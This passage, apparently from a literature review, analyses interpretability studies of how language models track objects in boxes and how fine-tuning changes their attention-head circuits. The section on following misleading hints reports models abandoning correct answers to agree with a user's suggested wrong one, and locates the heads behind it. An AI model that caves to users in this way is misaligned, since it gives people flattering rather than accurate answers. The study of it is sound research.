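The case with two pills is the most persuasive because its correct answer is clear, both models make the predicted mistake, and erasing the tag corrects nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. The impossible removal is more ambiguous. A person told to remove the hat from Box 0 might reasonably decide that the speaker named the wrong box and meant to get rid of the hat, and a model that leaves the hat out of Box 3 could be interpreting the text the same way.

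Objects that are removed and then put back are a problem mainly for the smaller model, Code Llama, where the repair mostly failed. Llama 3.1 70B almost always handled them correctly, and its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of prompts. Tang and colleagues explain that the model has to work out that the Put came after the Remove, and erasing a tag does not provide that order.

Omissions alone would be weak evidence for the tag, because Code Llama often leaves objects out anyway, but the repairs show that the tag caused many of these errors. However, Tang and colleagues report the best result from any single layer, so the repair looks somewhat more reliable than it would if they had chosen the layer in advance.

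#### Code training and the tag

Tang and colleagues did not trace circuits in Llama 2 13B, the base model of Code Llama 13B, but they included it when they repeated the ranking test on other models. In Llama 2 13B, too, a removed object ranked below the others even when the removal was from a different box than the one asked about. Mistral 7B showed the same effect, but Llama 2 7B did not show it clearly.

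Tang and colleagues describe these three as models without code pretraining, although Llama 2's general training data already included some code. The results for the 13B pair support their narrower conclusion well, that extra code training did not create the global removal. The test was designed to detect the effect within each model, so it cannot show whether code training made the tag stronger or weaker.

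### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A swap instruction need not name any object, so there may be no object token to tag. In Oh and Demberg's main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next instruction is to swap the items in Boxes S and R, so the correct answer to the question of what Box R contains is the sock.

They compare two ways a model could find the object in Box R after the swap. It could update the pairings at the swap, so that R goes with the sock from then on, or it could keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when it needs the answer. The second method, which they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, uses the binding IDs that mark which box and object belong together. A question about either swapped box leads to the object with the other box's ID, while a question about any other box leads to that box's own object. For Box R, the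 model switches from the first statement's ID to the second's and reads "sock" from where the text first mentioned it.

#### Following the information

Using 300 examples, Oh and Demberg first copied Gemma 2 9B's internal states, one token and one layer at a time, between prompts that differed only in one of the boxes or in the object. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap instruction onwards. Information about the object went from its original mention to the answer in the later layers, without passing through the box labels. If the model had rewritten the pairings, the object information would be expected to pass through the updated boxes.

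They also copied the state at the full stop after the swap instruction, where a complete update could already be in place, and asked about all three boxes. This changed the answer only for the box in the original question. Copying the state at the final colon, just before the answer, had a stronger effect on every box. The comparison is slightly biased towards their hypothesis, because copying the last token of a prompt nearly always has a large effect, and an updated state could be spread over several tokens rather than stored at the full stop. Both findings held with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

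These causal tests agree with Tang and colleagues' probing results. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together, because a probe can miss information that the model uses.

#### Five groups of heads

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved. They took the groups in Llama-7B as a guide to interpretation, but searched for the heads afresh. In the order in which the model runs them, the groups are:

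1. **Binding anchors** write information about the identity of the relevant box into the residual stream.
2. **Swap position transmitters** pick up this information and pass it on along the swap.
3. **Position updaters** attend to an earlier mention of a box, which the transmitters help to select, and obtain the updated binding.
4. **Dereferencers** read that binding at the end of the prompt and use it to select a place in the text.
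5. **Answer retrievers** attend to the object there and raise its logit.

The last two groups resemble the Position Transmitters and Value Fetchers in Llama-7B. Oh and Demberg pruned the candidate heads with the same 1% rule as Prakash and colleagues. The table shows how many heads remained in each group, in the order of the list above, and how accurate each model was with only those heads working normally.

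| Model | Heads in each group | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0, 1, 9, 17, 11 | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8, 9, 18, 29, 19 | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0, 4, 5, 20, 13 | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 2, 4, 25, 8 | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The circuits recover most of the models' accuracy, but the scoring is lenient. An answer counts as correct if the right object has a higher logit than the other candidates, so choosing at random among three objects scores 0.33, about the same as the random heads. In Gemma 2 9B, the right object's average lead over the other candidates fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit, a much larger loss than one would expect from the accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B the lead rose from 0.84 to 2.32, similar to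 the Llama-7B result, where disabling heads outside the circuit made the model more accurate.

The full chain of five groups appears in only two of the four models. In Gemma 2 9B, no binding anchor survived pruning. Oh and Demberg suggest that earlier processing may already have put the information at the right tokens. Only one swap position transmitter survived, in layer 17, and three of the nine position updaters are in layers 0, 8 and 16, too early to receive its output. The evidence is much stronger for the late groups than for the early ones, as it was in Llama-7B.

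#### The pointer test

Oh and Demberg showed that the dereferencers select a place in the text but do not carry the object itself. They copied the attention weights, which determine the positions a head reads from, without copying the information it reads there.

The counterfactual prompt puts an egg in Box S in the first statement and a tree in Box R in the second. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the model has to read the first statement. In the original prompt, it has to read the sock from the second statement. If the dereferencers determine which statement the model reads, copying their attention weights from the counterfactual run into the original run should make it read the rabbit from the first statement. In Gemma 2 9B, copying them raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79.

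The control used a counterfactual prompt with different objects but the right answer in the same place. Copying the attention weights then raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26. For the answer retrievers, the changes were 2.17 for "rabbit" and −0.29 for "egg", so the answer retrievers may also help to select the place.

The large rise shows that the attention of these heads matters a great deal, but the control adds less than it seems to, because attention weights contain no words and the original prompt had no egg for the model to copy. More seriously, a patch that only stopped the model from applying the swap could also raise "rabbit", since that is what Box R contained before the swap. A counterfactual prompt with its answer in the third statement would avoid this, because the predicted word would then be "toy", which is wrong both before and after the swap.

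The dereferencers had a similar role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B. In all three, intervening on the answer retrievers raised "egg" and lowered "rabbit". Oh and Demberg take this to mean that the answer retrievers deal with the object itself. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with an intervention that copies only attention weights, unless the changed attention affects the word indirectly.

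#### Queries, keys and model families

The pointer test shows the result of a match between the question and a place in the text, but not what the model matches. Oh and Demberg proposed that the dereferencers compare binding IDs, with an ID in the query at the final colon and matching IDs in the keys of the boxes and objects. To test this, they averaged the queries over prompts with different words but the same ID, which gave an average query $\mu^Q(k)$ for each ID $k$. They then changed the ID that a head was searching for, from $i$ to $j$:

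$$q \leftarrow q + \mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i)$$

They changed the IDs in the keys in the same way. If heads match IDs in the query to IDs in the keys, changing either should redirect attention to the other statement, and the effects of changing both should cancel out. The table gives the shift in attention towards the other statement, measured as the change in the log ratio of attention between the two statements.

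| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B fits the prediction well. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and the effects of changing both the query and the keys did not cancel out, so the binding information seems to be mostly in the keys. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same result when Oh and Demberg kept only the prompts it answered correctly, so its lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

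Oh and Demberg describe this as a difference between model families, but their evidence for the Gemma family comes mostly from one model. In Gemma 3 12B, the shifts have the right signs but are about a tenth as large, and altering the query changed the most attended statement in only 4% of prompts, compared with 8% for a random direction. They also assume that binding IDs add up linearly, and acknowledge that their method may underestimate a signal stored in another form.

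In both families, the object's own key affected the answer most. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the IDs on the objects alone raised the logit of the other object by 4.35. Changing them on the box labels alone redirected attention but raised that logit by only 0.04.

### Compared with the Llama-7B circuit

Researchers have traced fixed pairings, added objects and swaps with path patching, and the final steps are similar in all three cases. Heads near the end of the prompt get a position or binding ID from earlier heads, and later heads use it to copy the object from a place where the text mentions it. Code Llama and the Gemma and Llama models were trained separately from Llama-7B, so this part of the circuit has developed in more than one training run.

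The start of the process varies with the instruction. An addition uses mostly different Position Detectors and Structure Readers from the description, but they produce a signal of the same form. A swap requires a further step that exchanges one binding ID for another. Removal instead depends on a mark on the object and makes no clear use of position.

This is a reason to expect arithmetic training to help more with added objects than with removed ones. In Llama-7B, the improvement appeared in the outputs of the Value Fetchers and, to a lesser extent, the Position Transmitters. Models use both groups for added objects as well as fixed pairings, so improving them should help a model name an added object. It would not stop a remove tag from suppressing the pill in the wrong box. Running Llama-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on object-first prompts with a single Put, and separately with a single Remove,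 would test this with little compute.

Neither study compared a model's circuit before and after fine-tuning, and their prompts differ in ways that could affect the mechanism. Oh and Demberg named the box before the object, which makes the label available at the object token, while Tang and colleagues named the object first.

Neither study traced a circuit through several operations on the same box; the path patching covered one addition or one swap at a time. Given two solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave the full correct answer 91% of the time after one state-changing operation on the box, and still 57% of the time after seven. Nobody has yet shown which heads put those operations in the right order.

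## Whether the finding holds for other tasks

Several groups have compared models before and after further training on tasks other than boxes. Some results support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a model's existing circuits, and others show limits to that idea. The groups also measured different things. A tuned model can keep an old ability but perform it with different heads, or keep the same heads and connect them differently.

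### Small models with known abilities

Nobody knows exactly what a large model can do before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer without any training, and trained the others on strings from an artificial grammar.

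In the main experiment, small transformers learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 30% of the counting questions were about the letter *b*, and most of the rest were about *a*. Fine-tuning then taught the models to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1.

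Jain and colleagues describe a model that does this as computing $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old ability (counting *a*) and $g$, which they call a wrapper, is a small transformation (adding 1). An old ability is strongly relevant to the new task if some wrapper around it works on every input, and weakly relevant if the wrapper works only on the fine-tuning data. Counting *a* is weakly relevant here, because adding 1 gives the wrong answer for any string that breaks the pattern.

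Models that had rarely seen questions about *b* in pretraining learned the wrapper. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made them count *a* again and ruined their answers about *b*. In most settings a probe could still read the count of *a* from the tuned model's internal vectors. Models that had often seen questions about *b* learned to count it properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Jain and colleagues conclude that these models amplified an ability they already had, which is the closest match to the box result.

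They also trained the tuned models to count *a* again. Models with a strongly relevant ability recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and models with a weakly relevant one within 3,000. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so for weakly relevant abilities the neuron removals are better evidence that the old ability survived.

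The results depend on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Most of the results come from a rate a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. At a rate only ten times smaller than in pretraining, probes recovered the count of *a* less well from the models with a weakly relevant ability. In the Tracr model, attention moved away from *a* only at this larger rate, and only when the fine-tuning data did not contain the pattern.

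A test on models that write children's stories gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some methods had barely removed the twists, leaving them in 44% to 69% of stories, so the fairest comparison uses the method that lowered the share to 12%, the same as in a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, 44% to 56% of the tuned models' stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's.

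All of this is good evidence that old abilities survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether new ones appear. Jain and colleagues infer that their models learned to count *b* during fine-tuning.

### Following misleading hints

Gupta and colleagues studied what they call caving, which people often blame on assistant training. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to B if the user adds "I think the answer is B." They tested this with four kinds of hint on six model families.

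In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters or slightly fewer, restoring eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Some of the eight heads, called readers, attend to the letter of the suggested option. Others, called writers, mostly attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer.

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether assistant training had changed the weights of these heads. They copied the heads' query and output weights from the base model into the assistant model. In the notation used for weight patching, the replacement was

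$$h_T(r_T) \;\longrightarrow\; h_B(r_T)$$

The assistant model gave in about as often as before, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two models. Cross-model activation patching could not resolve this question for the box task.

Assistant training mostly changed when the heads act. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it then caved at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Even without fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22% to 69% on questions where an assistant model caves.

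Training also changed how strongly hints affect the answer. In 12 of 13 comparisons between public checkpoints of the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 model families, hints had more effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning than just before it. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between two such checkpoints in the six layers below the first reader head. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping them only at the reader heads did not change the effect in Tulu and moved it less than half of the way in OLMo. Much of the strengthening therefore seems to happen in the layers that feed the circuit.

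The first control for this experiment failed because, in Tulu, some random sets of layers moved the effect as much as the chosen six. Those sets included the layer with the main writer head. New random sets that avoided the circuit's own layers moved less than 30% of the difference. The difference between the checkpoints may therefore also act through the writer head's layer.

Further training does not always strengthen this circuit. When base and assistant models both read the questions as plain text, assistant training significantly reduced caving in four of six models. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B is less easily swayed by hints than the Tulu version built on the same base model. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the heads they identified, and found these heads play a modest role when the model writes free-form answers.

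### Information that the answer does not use

*Represented but misread* adds a case where the base model has the information but answers badly. It compares six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments: whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a statement is true, including statements with a negation. For each judgment, it compares each model's answers with those of linear probes on that model's internal vectors.

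Probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their average sensitivity ($d'$) by 0.34. $d'$ is the distance between the model's average responses to the two kinds of text, in standard deviations, and 0 means that the model can't tell them apart. For negated statements, the probes were almost perfect in every model. Several base models answered poorly, but post-training fixed this.

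*Represented but misread* also locates the change by swapping internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onwards, the states at the words after the text carried the change, while the states at the text itself mostly did not. Post-training had therefore mainly changed how the model turns what it has read into an answer. The change was not confined to the last layers, since for authorship the altered weights were in the early layers of both models that had intermediate checkpoints.

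In a further experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. The probes' accuracy changed little. Fine-tuning can therefore leave the relevant information intact while making the model worse at using it.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what fine-tuning can build on in a base model. A model that gets negated statements wrong may only need to learn to use information it already has. But a probe that can read whether a statement is true doesn't show that the model has any procedure for using that information.

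### The same heads with different connections

The studies described so far mostly involve abilities or information that the base model already had. Wang and colleagues, who followed circuits through fine-tuning on mathematics, instead chose problems that their base models did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 10–47% to 64–100%. They did most of the work on Pythia-1.4B and repeated part of it on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

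They looked for connections between components, called edges, and used a fast approximation to patching. For each edge, they compared the signal that passes along it on a normal prompt, $e_{\text{clean}}$, with the signal on a changed prompt, $e_{\text{corr}}$, such as one with another arithmetic operation. They then estimated how much swapping one for the other would change the loss $L$:

$$\text{score} = \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

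The gradient $\nabla_{e_k} L$ measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the signal. Averaging it over $m = 5$ points between the two signals gives a more reliable estimate than using a single point. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated the search at each of ten checkpoints.

Most components stayed in the circuit, but the edges changed much more. New components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers barely changed. LoRA and full fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

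A study that lists only heads can miss a change in how they connect. Suppose head 1 feeds head 3 and head 2 feeds head 4 before training, but head 1 feeds head 4 and head 2 feeds head 3 afterwards. All four heads are still in the circuit, but neither original connection remains. The comparison of the box circuits matched only heads, so it would show perfect overlap in this case.

The method also makes edges look less stable than components. A head can have hundreds of possible edges, and it stays in the circuit if any one of them stays. The circuit always contains 5% of all edges, so each edge that enters pushes another out, even if their scores are almost equal. Wang and colleagues tested how much the circuit changes when they alter the prompts, but did not subtract this variation from the change between checkpoints.

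There is some evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA extra capacity in the five layers where edges had changed most, and compared this with adding the same capacity to five random layers. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, it was 82.7% and 77.5%, respectively. On multiplication and division, the two versions were within half a percentage point of each other.

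However, fine-tuning can greatly change which connections matter for a behaviour without giving the model a new ability. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) used LoRA to concentrate existing behaviours in as few connections as possible, while training the model to reproduce its original outputs. In 30 of the 32 combinations of four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one he could find in the unchanged model at similar accuracy, by a factor of about eight on average.

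Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the box study, but the two are compatible, since both found that most of the circuit's components remain after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested models on the same sort of problem they had trained them on, whereas Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic and tested on questions about boxes. In a base model that gets 10% of sums right, the circuit mostly produces wrong answers, so fine-tuning has little to strengthen.

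Some rewiring may have happened in the arithmetic models too. The CMAP results limit how extensive it could have been, since Llama-7B could use the signals from the tuned Position Transmitters. Running the edge search on the box task in Llama-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B would show how much the connections changed.

### Different heads with the same algorithm

Conversely, the heads can change while the procedure stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this during pretraining in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

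One task was to complete a sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. "Name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it, much as Value Fetchers copy an object. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that helps to continue sequences lost that role just as another head took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

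To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps and used path patching to measure how much of each step still ran through the expected type of head. The scores stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were generally above 50%. They ran this check only on the name task and warn that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, might behave differently.

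This is a second reason not to draw strong conclusions from the quarter of the box circuit's nodes that the new searches did not find. Heads can swap roles during ordinary training without any change in the method, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had both been trained further. However, circuits were more stable in larger Pythia models than in small ones, so heads may swap roles less often in a seven-billion-parameter model.

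### New heads after training to reason

The best evidence that fine-tuning forms new heads comes from models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared Qwen models with versions trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, once on written solutions and once with reinforcement learning, and traced a circuit every 100 steps. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the tuned model's circuit but not in the base model's.

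About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit remained after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and many others were added. Training on written solutions also added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained at the end. These additions were larger and lasted longer than any shown for the box task, and heads accumulated similarly in a Llama model given the same training. Reinforcement learning added only a few heads, which came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of pathways the model already has.

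They tested how much the new heads matter by setting the outputs of five to ten of them to zero. The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and the easier AMC, for two sizes of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B: AIME | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
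| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results are weak evidence that the new heads do the reasoning. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is a difference of one problem, and the larger model solved four more problems without the new heads than with them. On the AMC, disabling old heads lowered the smaller model's score more than disabling new ones did.

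In the models that learned from written solutions, disabling about ten new heads had a far greater effect, often bringing scores close to zero. But zeroing a few heads can break a small model in ways unrelated to reasoning, as zeroing the trivia heads did here. A comparison with ten random heads from the same layers would show whether the new heads matter more than others.

The prompts are a bigger problem. Park and colleagues traced the base model's circuit on openings typical of its answers, such as "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's circuit on its own openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may therefore appear new only because the base model was never given the reasoning model's openings to continue. Tracing both models on both kinds of opening would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the text.

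As on the box task, the "new" heads were already in the model before tuning, and some were probably already doing something useful. When Park and colleagues made the outputs of the emergent heads 1.3 times as large in the untuned model, its scores rose on one set of mathematics problems and fell sharply on the AIME. "Newly recruited" may therefore describe these heads better than "newly formed". Recruiting them did not always help, since the models that learned from written solutions began failing more problems than they began solving.

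A model that has learned to reason over several pages before answering differs from its base model far more than Goat-7B does from Llama-7B. Such training could plausibly bring many more heads into use, and the box-tracking results do not rule this out.

### How well the base model already did the task

The difference between these cases seems to be how well the base model could already do the task. Llama-7B could already look up most of the boxes, and most of its circuit survived fine-tuning. The base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already followed hints, and training changed when and how strongly they did so. Wang and colleagues' models failed most problems at first, and their connections changed a great deal.

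*Navigating by Old Maps* provides the most direct test because it uses the same measures for tasks that the model had and had not mastered. Its experiments fine-tune Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten passes through the data and trace the circuit 20 times in each pass. The distance between two circuits is the total change in the causal effect $I$ of every connection:

$$CD = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I(i \to j)^{\theta} - I(i \to j)^{\theta'} \right|$$

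Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights at the two points in training. *Navigating by Old Maps* reports that circuits changed less for tasks the model had already mastered than for those it had not. Attention changed much more than the MLPs did, which matters for the box task because its circuit consists of attention heads.

A large distance could mean that a circuit has moved or only that it has become stronger, since doubling the effect of every existing connection would also produce a large value. More importantly, mastering a task beforehand reduced the change but did not prevent it. Mistral-7B began with more than 85% accuracy on a task about choosing the right pronoun, yet fine-tuning still replaced many of its important components. Circuits changed substantially even when the initial accuracy was 100%.

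So prior ability makes a circuit more likely to survive, but does not guarantee it. Other differences between the studies could also explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues trained directly on the tasks they tested, which puts more pressure on the relevant circuit than training on arithmetic does on a circuit for boxes. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a base model may have the necessary information but fail to use it, as with the negated statements.

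Llama-7B could provide a cleaner test because it is fairly good at looking up fixed pairings but got only about 4% of questions right when operations had changed the box's contents. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on each kind of question, with the same amount of data, and use the same search rule to compare the heads and connections before and after. If the effect of fine-tuning depends on prior ability, the lookup circuit should mostly survive, while the copy trained on changing boxes should use many more heads or connect its existing ones differently.
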